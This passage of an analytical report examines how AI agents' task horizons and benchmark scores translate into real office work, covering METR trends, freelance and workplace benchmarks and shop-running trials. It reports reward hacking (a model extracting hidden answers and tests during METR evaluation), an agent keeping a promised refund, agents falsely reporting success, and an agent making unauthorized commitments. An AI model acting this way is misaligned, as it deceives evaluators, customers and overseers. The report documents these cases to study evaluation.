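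The fifty-fold ratio, from 2 minutes to 100, spans this flat stretch, which accounts for nearly four of its 5.6 doublings. If desktop tasks resemble software tasks here, agents could get through those doublings quickly, and the formula would overstate the lag. Scores on OSWorld did rise fast, from 42.5% in spring 2025 to above the human score by April 2026. There is no similar flat stretch beyond 30 minutes, at least on METR's tasks.

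### When the fields grow at different speeds

If the leading field doubles every D₁ days and the trailing field every D₂ days, there are two lags to calculate. With r as the ratio of horizons today, they are

- time since the leader was where the trailing field is now: D₁ × log₂(r)
- time until the trailing field reaches the leader's present level: D₂ × log₂(r)

Suppose the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 131 days in software and every 196 days in messy office work. If software agents can now complete tasks fifty times as long, office agents are where software agents were 24 months ago, but they will need 36 months to get to where software agents are today. A forecaster needs the second figure. The ratio also keeps widening, to about 95 after one year. The 24 and 36 months in the table may therefore both be correct, as measures of different things rather than low and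 high estimates of the same one.

There are good reasons to suspect that the speeds differ. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR found similar trends across fields, which is evidence against a difference, but that finding dates from 2025, and most of the tasks it compared also had answer keys.

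Data from inside the AI companies suggest that the gap is widening. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), on how its own researchers use agents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the results with what METR's trend would imply for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work. With similar data from Google, the ratio was 41. At 131 days per doubling, these ratios give lags of 22 and 23 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, closing the gap will take longer than these lags.

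Naam's ratios compare a measurement with an extrapolation. METR had no reliable horizons for these models, so Naam inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which meant extending METR's scale beyond the 16 hours that METR trusts. The extrapolation could account for some of the 33-fold gap.

A more cautious comparison gives a shorter lag. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably around two to four hours. Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours on METR's tasks, which is four to eight times as long. At 131 days per doubling, that is a lag of nine to 13 months. This is probably a minimum, because the models of late 2026 presumably have horizons well above 16 hours on METR's tasks.

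Results also vary widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the computing that produces a model's answers. Both kinds of task come from the same company, and much of the work is close to the software tasks on which METR's measure works best. Agents' success there seems to depend on the kind of task at least as much as on its length.

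Nobody has measured D₂ for work that requires judgment. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Until someone measures D₂ for this work, a forecaster should use a range of values, with 131 days near the fast end.

### Where the measure breaks down

An agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and METR is running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it has measured human times for five of those. Cotra writes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time. The horizon depends on the few that remain, so one or two flawed tasks can move it by many hours, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. More long tasks would help, but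 somebody would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

Cheating causes even larger errors. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it added code to its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The measured horizon therefore depended on how METR treated these runs.

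| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings in the conversion formula, or about 20 months at 131 days per doubling. The scoring rule alone therefore makes nearly as much difference as the whole lag between software and computer use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR's position to that of someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, and who would have to question the scale.

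METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The usual rule is the most relevant for an employer, because an agent that gets a supplier's invoice past the accounting checks by tampering with them hasn't reconciled the invoice.

The tasks are also much cleaner than ordinary work. METR's original study scored its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and agents did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests; a program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to its owners.

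SWE-bench is a benchmark in which AI repairs real open-source software. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, for reasons such as poor code quality and broken conventions. If reviewers rejected half of an agent's passing work at every task length, its rate of accepted work could never exceed 50%. GPT-5's success rate on 25-minute tasks would fall from 80% to 40%, and it would have no 50% horizon. This calculation overstates the effect, since reviewers probably reject fewer small changes than large ones, and they also send back work by people.

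In METR's November 2026 update, judgment was still a weak point for AI models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test designs had improved somewhat, with METR rating those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet that bar and still not be useful to METR's staff.

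A ten-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do any job that takes ten minutes. Epoch AI illustrates this with email. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and the best agents had a one-hour horizon on software by spring 2025, but people kept writing their own emails. Reliability is part of the explanation. If an agent's horizon is one hour at 50% reliability and about 15 minutes at 80%, extrapolating as in the GPT-5 table puts its 99% horizon below one minute.

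Missing context is an obstacle here too, as it was with the chair invoice. A model can easily write a polite reply to a job offer, but it lacks information about whether the person wants the job or what the two sides said when they last talked. To supply this, a company might have to record its employees' conversations, which would create privacy problems.

Epoch also points out that a horizon applies only to the field in which it was measured. A similar analysis based on chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do almost no comparable work in other fields. The chess figures rest on a speculative link between playing strength and human time. Conversely, models can find a detail within seconds in a text that would take a person days to read.

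In some fields, the time a task takes a human barely predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link for questions about videos, and that other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Without a downward slope, a fitted curve has no meaningful 50% point, so there's no horizon to put into the conversion formula. A forecaster has to count how many finished jobs a client would accept instead.

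## Testing agents on whole jobs and on running a business

The most direct way to test whether agents meet the human standard is to give them jobs that clients have already paid people to do and compare the results. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) does this with freelance projects. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them, and by July 2026 the figure was about 16%. Scores on other tests of office work range from zero to over 70%. Much of this variation arises because the tests differ in how much of the job the tester has already done for the agent and in who decides whether the result is good enough.

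### Freelance projects at a client's standard

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very long ones pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, along with realistic pictures of the ring in two colors of gold. Others involve architecture, animation, audio, data analysis or web applications.

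An agent gets the client's brief and files and submits one finished product. Three human judges compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

The judges agree 94.4% of the time, about as often as two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). Because nearly every project fails, the figure doesn't show how consistently the judges recognize good work, which will matter more as agents produce more of it.

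The latest results are in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the index with Scale. The last two columns below convert the published rates into numbers of projects out of 240 and add a rough 95% interval for sampling error, which the leaderboard doesn't give.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Approximate interval |
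|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |

The increase is much too large to be luck, though "sixfold" is only approximate. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% in July, a difference of less than one project. These scores all predate GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so agents at the end of 2026 can probably do better.

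In the early runs, 45.6% of the failed projects contained amateurish work and 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that ended too soon. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. By July the failed projects looked better. Fable 5's ring was far more convincing than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's products and writes that no client would accept any of them as finished.

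Even this test leaves out much of what makes work messy. It excludes projects that involve talking to the client and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent that passed all 240 projects would be a very good freelancer for clients whose briefs are complete and don't change.

### Better models, better set-ups and a generous judge

The agents tested in July 2026 had much more help than those tested in October 2025. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the October agents had one hour and little relevant software. They also had at most $30 of computing per project. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where a project needed it, a powerful graphics chip. Their budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per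 token.

The researchers also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens each product, checks it against the brief and sends it back for changes until it approves the product or the money runs out. This improved results, but the researchers haven't published by how much.

The scaffold therefore accounts for part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, though probably not most of it. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and more software than the first agents, and it still scored under 4%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same improved set-up, apart from the budget, and the newer model scored nearly twice as high. Running an old model in the new scaffold would show the scaffold's effect more clearly.

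The budgets also give a ceiling on what an accepted project costs:

- Opus 4.8: $50 ÷ 0.083 ≈ $600
- Fable 5: $150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950

Clients paid freelancers $633 on average. Actual computing costs are lower than these ceilings because the researchers chose budgets that most runs wouldn't exhaust. But a client would have to inspect about six of Fable 5's products to find a good one, and the sum doesn't include the cost of checking them.

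Judging is expensive for the researchers too, so they built an automated judge, an agent that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the new one. They tuned it on four earlier agents until it passed about 3% of their work, as people had. On newer models, it was more lenient than people were. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33%. A forecaster relying on it would have concluded that the automation rate grew by a factor of nearly six between the earlier agents and Opus 4.8, when by the human count it grew by a factor of two and a half.

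For a bathroom redesign, a client wanted realistic pictures of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, and agents are bad at this kind of computer use. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in almost the same order as people did, so it can show which AI model is better but not how good either one is.

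Longer software tasks in METR's tests are harder for agents, but longer projects here aren't, because human time is a poor guide to difficulty across such varied work. Agents still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finish some programming and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham attribute the long hours in the public examples mostly to fiddly detail. Those hours reflect the patience required as much as the difficulty, and agents can easily keep at such work. For example, a freelancer reported 60 hours for a 3D model of some earbuds and five short animations.

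### Why GDPval and APEX-Agents give higher scores

In February 2026, the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. GDPval is OpenAI's test of digital work from 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a price quote for a medical equipment maker and compiling an investigator's report on an insurance claim. The comparison below comes from Brand and Burnham.

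| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Origin | Real freelance projects | Written by professionals | Written by professionals |
| Usual product | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Short text answer | Office documents |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones | Only what is needed |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
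| Judge | People, against a person's work | AI, against a list of facts | People, against a person's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The largest difference between GDPval and the freelance projects is probably the type of product required. Models were trained mainly on text and are much better at producing a report than an animation. The early scaffolds for the freelance projects put agents at a further disadvantage by providing free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop. Clear instructions explain only part of the order of the scores, because the freelance briefs, like GDPval's prompts, contain everything the agent needs. Task length can't explain the order, because GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long as APEX-Agents' and agents score higher on them.

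Who wrote the tasks may also matter. A freelancer's old project includes whatever nuisances the client caused, but a professional who makes up a task for a test has to invent them, and Brand and Burnham doubt that the pay always encouraged this. The APEX-Agents writers went further and used AI to help make tasks harder. They put each task among duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients, so an agent has to work out which papers belong to its case. These tasks resemble the chair invoice more closely than anything in GDPval does.

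Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on APEX-Agents in late September 2026, compared with 30% seven months earlier. The site now links to version 1.1 of the test, so some of the rise could come from the revision. Even so, agents seem to learn quickly to handle cluttered folders, at least when a program can check the answer for a set of facts.

It is less clear what these scores mean for employment. GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval by early 2026, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that the economic effects remained muted. In all three tests, the agent receives one prompt and works alone until it finishes. Nobody changes the request, and no company policy restricts the work. Brand and Burnham expect that even if agents earned near-perfect scores, people would still work in these professions, but would spend less time producing documents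 and more time delegating that work and checking the results.

### Epoch tests agents on its own work

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried a less formal method in February 2026. He chose three tasks he and his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting agents to attempt each one, and considered whether he would use the result.

In the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild a web page where visitors experiment with an economic model of automation. The model has over 40 parameters. The agent quickly made a working site, but its predictions differed greatly from those on the original page, and it lacked the feature for comparing two settings. In the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data that Ho supplied. Ho gave it about 40 editorial comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather start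 again.

The third and dullest task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its Substack newsletter, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser, couldn't select the whole text and began copying it block by block. ChatGPT's agent moved the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

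All three attempts failed, though Ho thought it more likely than not that agents would be able to do each task by early 2029. He was the only judge and made little effort to improve the agents' performance, so his trial mainly shows what a busy person would have experienced that month. Epoch has since turned the idea into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports, which covers five kinds of staff work, such as graphic design and planning research.

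In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded agents' work against lists of what Epoch would expect from an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the items. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Agents often met the easier items but missed the ones needed to make the work usable. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

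GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, which a careless reader could have published. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a crowded chart that was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

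The six models that failed when Hong repeated the exercise in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on the ECI.

The zero is partly a result of how Epoch keeps its list of tasks, and doesn't mean agents have made no progress. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If testers drop each task once an agent can do it, agents will always fail the ones that remain. Anyone using the reports to date A should count the removed tasks too.

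### A working day among colleagues

Office workers usually don't get complete instructions. They have to notice what needs doing and depend on other people to get it done. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether agents can work this way in 56 simulated companies. In each, an agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has routine duties and a project that involves several departments and includes work only colleagues can complete. New events interrupt both. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

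Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, Fable 5.2's score has a margin of about 12 points either way, but it leads most other models by far more than that. An employer that picks a cheaper model may be using an agent that rarely gets through a day without a mistake.

Fable 5.2 completes most of these workdays but none of Epoch's tasks to an employee's standard. Weak judgment could explain the difference. In ORGWorld, a program can check whether the agent followed the handbook and met the deadline, whereas Epoch's tasks also depend on qualities that no program can check, such as whether a chart is pleasant to read.

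ORGWorld has no human score, so nobody knows how many of its 56 days a competent office worker would solve. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) had 54 professionals work through the same days as the agents. It has 100 workdays in 60 occupations, with 482 simulated colleagues who have their own roles and goals. The technical work is deliberately easy, and an agent passes if it does its job without deciding, promising or revealing anything it shouldn't.

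On one day, the agent is programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast replaces a local show. The agent updates the listings and tells the newsroom. In two of three runs, GPT-6.2 Astra also offered an advertiser another slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the best agent in the test. It solved 68.2% of days on a single attempt, 84.0% at least once in three attempts and 50.0% every time. If its failures were pure chance, three attempts would give these results:

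- at least one success: 1 − (1 − 0.682)³ ≈ 97%
- three successes: 0.682³ ≈ 32%

The actual figures are closer together, so the agent handles half the days reliably, never solves about a sixth, and succeeds only some of the time on the remaining third. An employer could safely hand over the reliable days if there were a way to identify them in advance.

Averaged across models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness. The average agent matched the professionals on discretion and outperformed them on everything else. Many of the professionals also fell short of a perfect day, which makes it hard to treat one as the human standard. However, the professionals were new to these firms, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers also kept only tasks that at least one of four AI models had failed, so agents look worse on this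 test than they would on ordinary work.

### Leaving an agent in charge of a shop

Most bad decisions take longer than a single workday to lose money. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, introduced Vending-Bench, which covers a longer period by having an agent run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 fee each day. It finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is what the business is worth at the end.

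Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844. But every model had runs that failed, usually after a small misunderstanding about a delivery. In one, the agent concluded that its business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the $2 fee and tried to report a crime to the FBI. These failures didn't coincide with a full context window, so running out of context doesn't seem to explain them.

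In late 2025 Andon Labs replaced the test with a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make over $60,000. Opus 4.6 made part of its profit by promising a customer a refund and not sending it, which a tester who scores only the money would miss. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, but a human manager would probably not have taken that as permission to cheat customers.

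Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested an agent on a real business. In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and lost roughly a fifth of it.

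The agent's mistakes in running the shop came from poor judgment, not poor arithmetic. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into discounts, and it gave all employees a discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. For a time, it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. For about a day, it also insisted that it was a person who could make deliveries in a blue blazer.

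In the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude, gave the agent proper records of customers and stock, and required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less, because it approved most requests for generous treatment. Customers could still persuade the first agent to make bad decisions. It was ready to agree to an onion futures contract until someone pointed out that US law forbids them. At *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters set out to trick an agent running a similar machine, and it gave away a PlayStation and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

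Andon Labs has since put AI managers in charge of a shop and a café. These businesses are even harder to use as tests, because their staff can quietly fix a manager's mistakes and the novelty of an AI manager attracts some customers.

In the AI Village, which the group AI Digest started in April 2025, several agents work toward a goal in public for weeks. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. Four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first month, and the agents later organized an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Viewers could give them advice in the early months, so it is hard to know how much the agents achieved alone. They also lost a lot of time to trouble with ordinary tasks such as sharing a document, and one agent referred for days to a list of 93 contacts that it had never had.

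Most of these results come from models that are now a year or more old, so they are weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would run a shop. In each case the agent had to deal with people who wanted something from it, which exposed failures that no test with a complete brief could reveal.

### Choices for a tester

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it succeeded. In one analysis in *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from the software company Zapier, between 72% and 91% of three models' failures ended with the agent reporting success. A different model is also an unreliable judge unless it knows exactly what to look for. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade workdays without the list of checks, four missed more than half of the failures. With the list, a model could do the grading, as long as it quoted evidence for each verdict and a program confirmed that the quotation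 existed. Where nobody can write such a list in advance, as with the engagement ring, the tester has to pay people to grade the work.

Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring diverge on whole jobs too, as they did on OSWorld 2.0. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, gave agents 101 programming assignments in simulated firms where 26 colleagues each knew part of what the software had to do. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests and completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Simple multiplication produces a gap of that size. Suppose an assignment has six requirements and the agent's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

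| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all six |
|---|---|
| 63% | 6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 98% | 89% |

By this reckoning, partial credit gives early warning because it climbs steadily while the share of finished jobs stays near zero and then rises quickly. But the warning can be false. Xuan also gave two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, all the requirements at the start, and the share of tests they passed rose by about 16 points. Starting from 63%, that increase should have lifted completed assignments from 6% to 24%, but they didn't rise at all. Something in the remaining requirements was hard in a way that better information couldn't fix. Testers should therefore publish both scores and use the share of finished jobs to date A.

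The budget should reflect what the employer would otherwise pay a person. A lower budget understates what agents can do, as the one-hour limit probably did in the first freelance runs, and a much higher one produces successes that cost more than hiring a person. Spending more on reasoning also prevents some errors more than others. In *CoworkerBench*, agents that reasoned for longer made 30% fewer errors where they neglected something they should have done, but only 10% fewer where they did something they shouldn't have. A firm therefore can't expect longer reasoning alone to stop an agent from promising too much.

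The hardest choice is how long a trial should run, because a longer trial shows more about one agent but gives fewer results from which to generalize about others. The freelance index provides 240 results per model, ORGWorld 56, and a real shop one. Results from a long trial can also be out of date by the time it ends. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, so by the end of a six-month test of an agent running a shop, the developer would already have replaced the model, perhaps twice. Simulations avoid this delay by running a year in hours or days, but their customers and suppliers are also software.

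## Finding what causes the lag

The forecast depends on why an agent fails, and a failed job alone doesn't reveal the reason. Suppose an agent gets the chair invoice wrong one time in three. If it makes random slips, newer models should make fewer of them, and a forecaster can extend the trend. If it fails because nobody wrote down how the company treats part deliveries, a one-page memo might fix the problem tomorrow. But if the work takes a year in the accounts department to learn, the date when agents can do it may depend on an invention whose timing nobody can predict.

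Five explanations come up most often. A sixth, opposing view is that agents lack only the right tools and information. Each implies that agents will fail at different tasks.

### Small errors over many steps

The simplest explanation for the lag is that errors compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% over 100 steps. A model can therefore answer single questions almost perfectly and still fail most long jobs.

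Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find H, the number of steps an agent can complete at success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete tasks of H = 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete tasks of H = 693. The better agent would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, so progress would seem to have stalled even though the agent could handle real jobs ten times as long.

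The researchers then checked whether models make errors at a constant rate. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the task required no planning or outside information. Even the best of seven open models, which was nearly perfect on the first turn, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors a model had in its record, the more new ones it made, and this was also true of larger models. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, which is about one error in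 9,750 steps if its errors were independent.

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon on software tasks at only two to four hours. Adding numbers is far easier than choosing actions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that by 2025 the best models no longer failed mainly because they made mistakes carrying out a known plan.

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes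 and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which is fairly close for such noisy data.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalyzed the data with a more flexible curve. If h is the 50% horizon, Hamilton's curve for a task of length t is

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change from older models to newer ones, and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as its horizon, an agent has a 6% chance of success under the half-life model and a 20% chance with k = 0.6. A person with the same horizon would have a 31% chance.

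On tasks shorter than the horizon, the correction lowers the predicted success rate, so agents are predicted to become dependable later. The table shows how long agents would take to go from a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length to a higher rate, if horizons double every 131 days.

| Required success rate | Wait with a constant failure rate | Wait with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 12 months |
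| 90% | 12 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 26 months | 44 months |
| 99.9% | 41 months | 68 months |

The lower rows are very rough. Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

A falling failure rate may mean that agents recover from their mistakes, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Most runs on hard tasks fail early, so the runs that last are mostly on easy tasks, and the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Repeated runs suggest that mixing accounts for a good part of the decline. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours and always failed on another third. If the failures were random slips, nearly all of these tasks would have had both successes and failures.

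The kinds of failure also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together, then had a model sort the failures into seven categories. Only one category covers earlier errors building up, while the others include forgotten constraints, false assumptions and bad plans, such as deleting a database backup before the transfer has finished. Failures of planning and memory came to dominate as tasks grew longer. If every step carried the same risk of the same errors, longer tasks would have more failures but roughly the same mix of them. The researchers checked the model's sorting against human labels on only 40 runs, though agreement was good.

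Agents also differ in how many turns they take to complete a task. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns on average and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. If each turn had a 99% chance of success, a 24-turn run would succeed 79% of the time and a 60-turn run 55% of the time. An agent can improve as much by taking fewer turns as by making fewer errors per turn.

### Training on what a program can check

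Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of a huge number of attempts. Software can score a mathematics answer or a piece of code at almost no cost, but a person has to look at a chart to judge whether it is easy to read. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on work that software can score, and most tests of reasoning consist of such work.

Long jobs also make the cause of the lag harder to find. If an agent gets through each stage of a ten-stage job 60% of the time, it finishes 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% of its attempts. A developer would need about 165 runs to see one success, and that success wouldn't show which stage had gone better than usual. *The Horizon Gap* found the same problem across the 1,547 papers it surveyed, and reports that researchers respond by scoring the steps along the way. It warns forecasters that scores can rise faster than ability if training and testing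 rely on the same ideas about what counts as progress.

A small industry supplies training tasks whose results are easy to check. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a chain of suppliers building practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He thinks this effort would be pointless if AI were close to learning as people do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, each new kind of work needs its own training.

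AutomationBench shows how fast scores can rise when a program can grade the work. It gives agents business tasks across 47 simulated applications and checks the final records. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) reported in April that the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks. By December, the best results listed by Zapier ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Developers can train on 600 tasks that Zapier has made public. Whether they did is unclear, but the rise is what this explanation predicts. On Epoch AI's staff tasks, which people grade, agents still produced nothing acceptable over the autumn, but Epoch drops tasks once they are solved, which exaggerates the contrast.

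MirrorCode shows a similar contrast in task length. Epoch and METR have agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code, and let them work alone for weeks. In July the best model scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, whereas earlier in the year agents had failed to move a finished article onto a website, which takes a person two hours. Being easy to check isn't enough by itself, though, since the best model still fell well short of a full score on MirrorCode.

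Some of this training carries over to new situations. GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although a program scores those too. If training on checkable tasks is the main cause of the lag, the lag should end one field at a time, starting with fields where someone can write a good test. A trend from software wouldn't predict when it will end in editing, management or research planning. That would depend on when AI judges become good enough to replace human ones, and so far they have been too lenient.

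### No learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel offered a different explanation. He rejected the idea that existing models would transform the economy even if progress stopped. He argued that large companies hadn't reorganized around AI because it is hard to get the models to do ordinary human labor, not because their managers were stodgy. He drew partly on his experience of spending perhaps more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast.

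He thought continual learning was missing. A model's weights stay the same while it works, so a correction lasts only while it remains in the context window or in notes the scaffold saves.

Others in the field disagreed about how hard this is to fix. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever sided with Patel, who has since moved his forecasts earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The newsletter Interconnects called it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", which managing the model's context better could solve.

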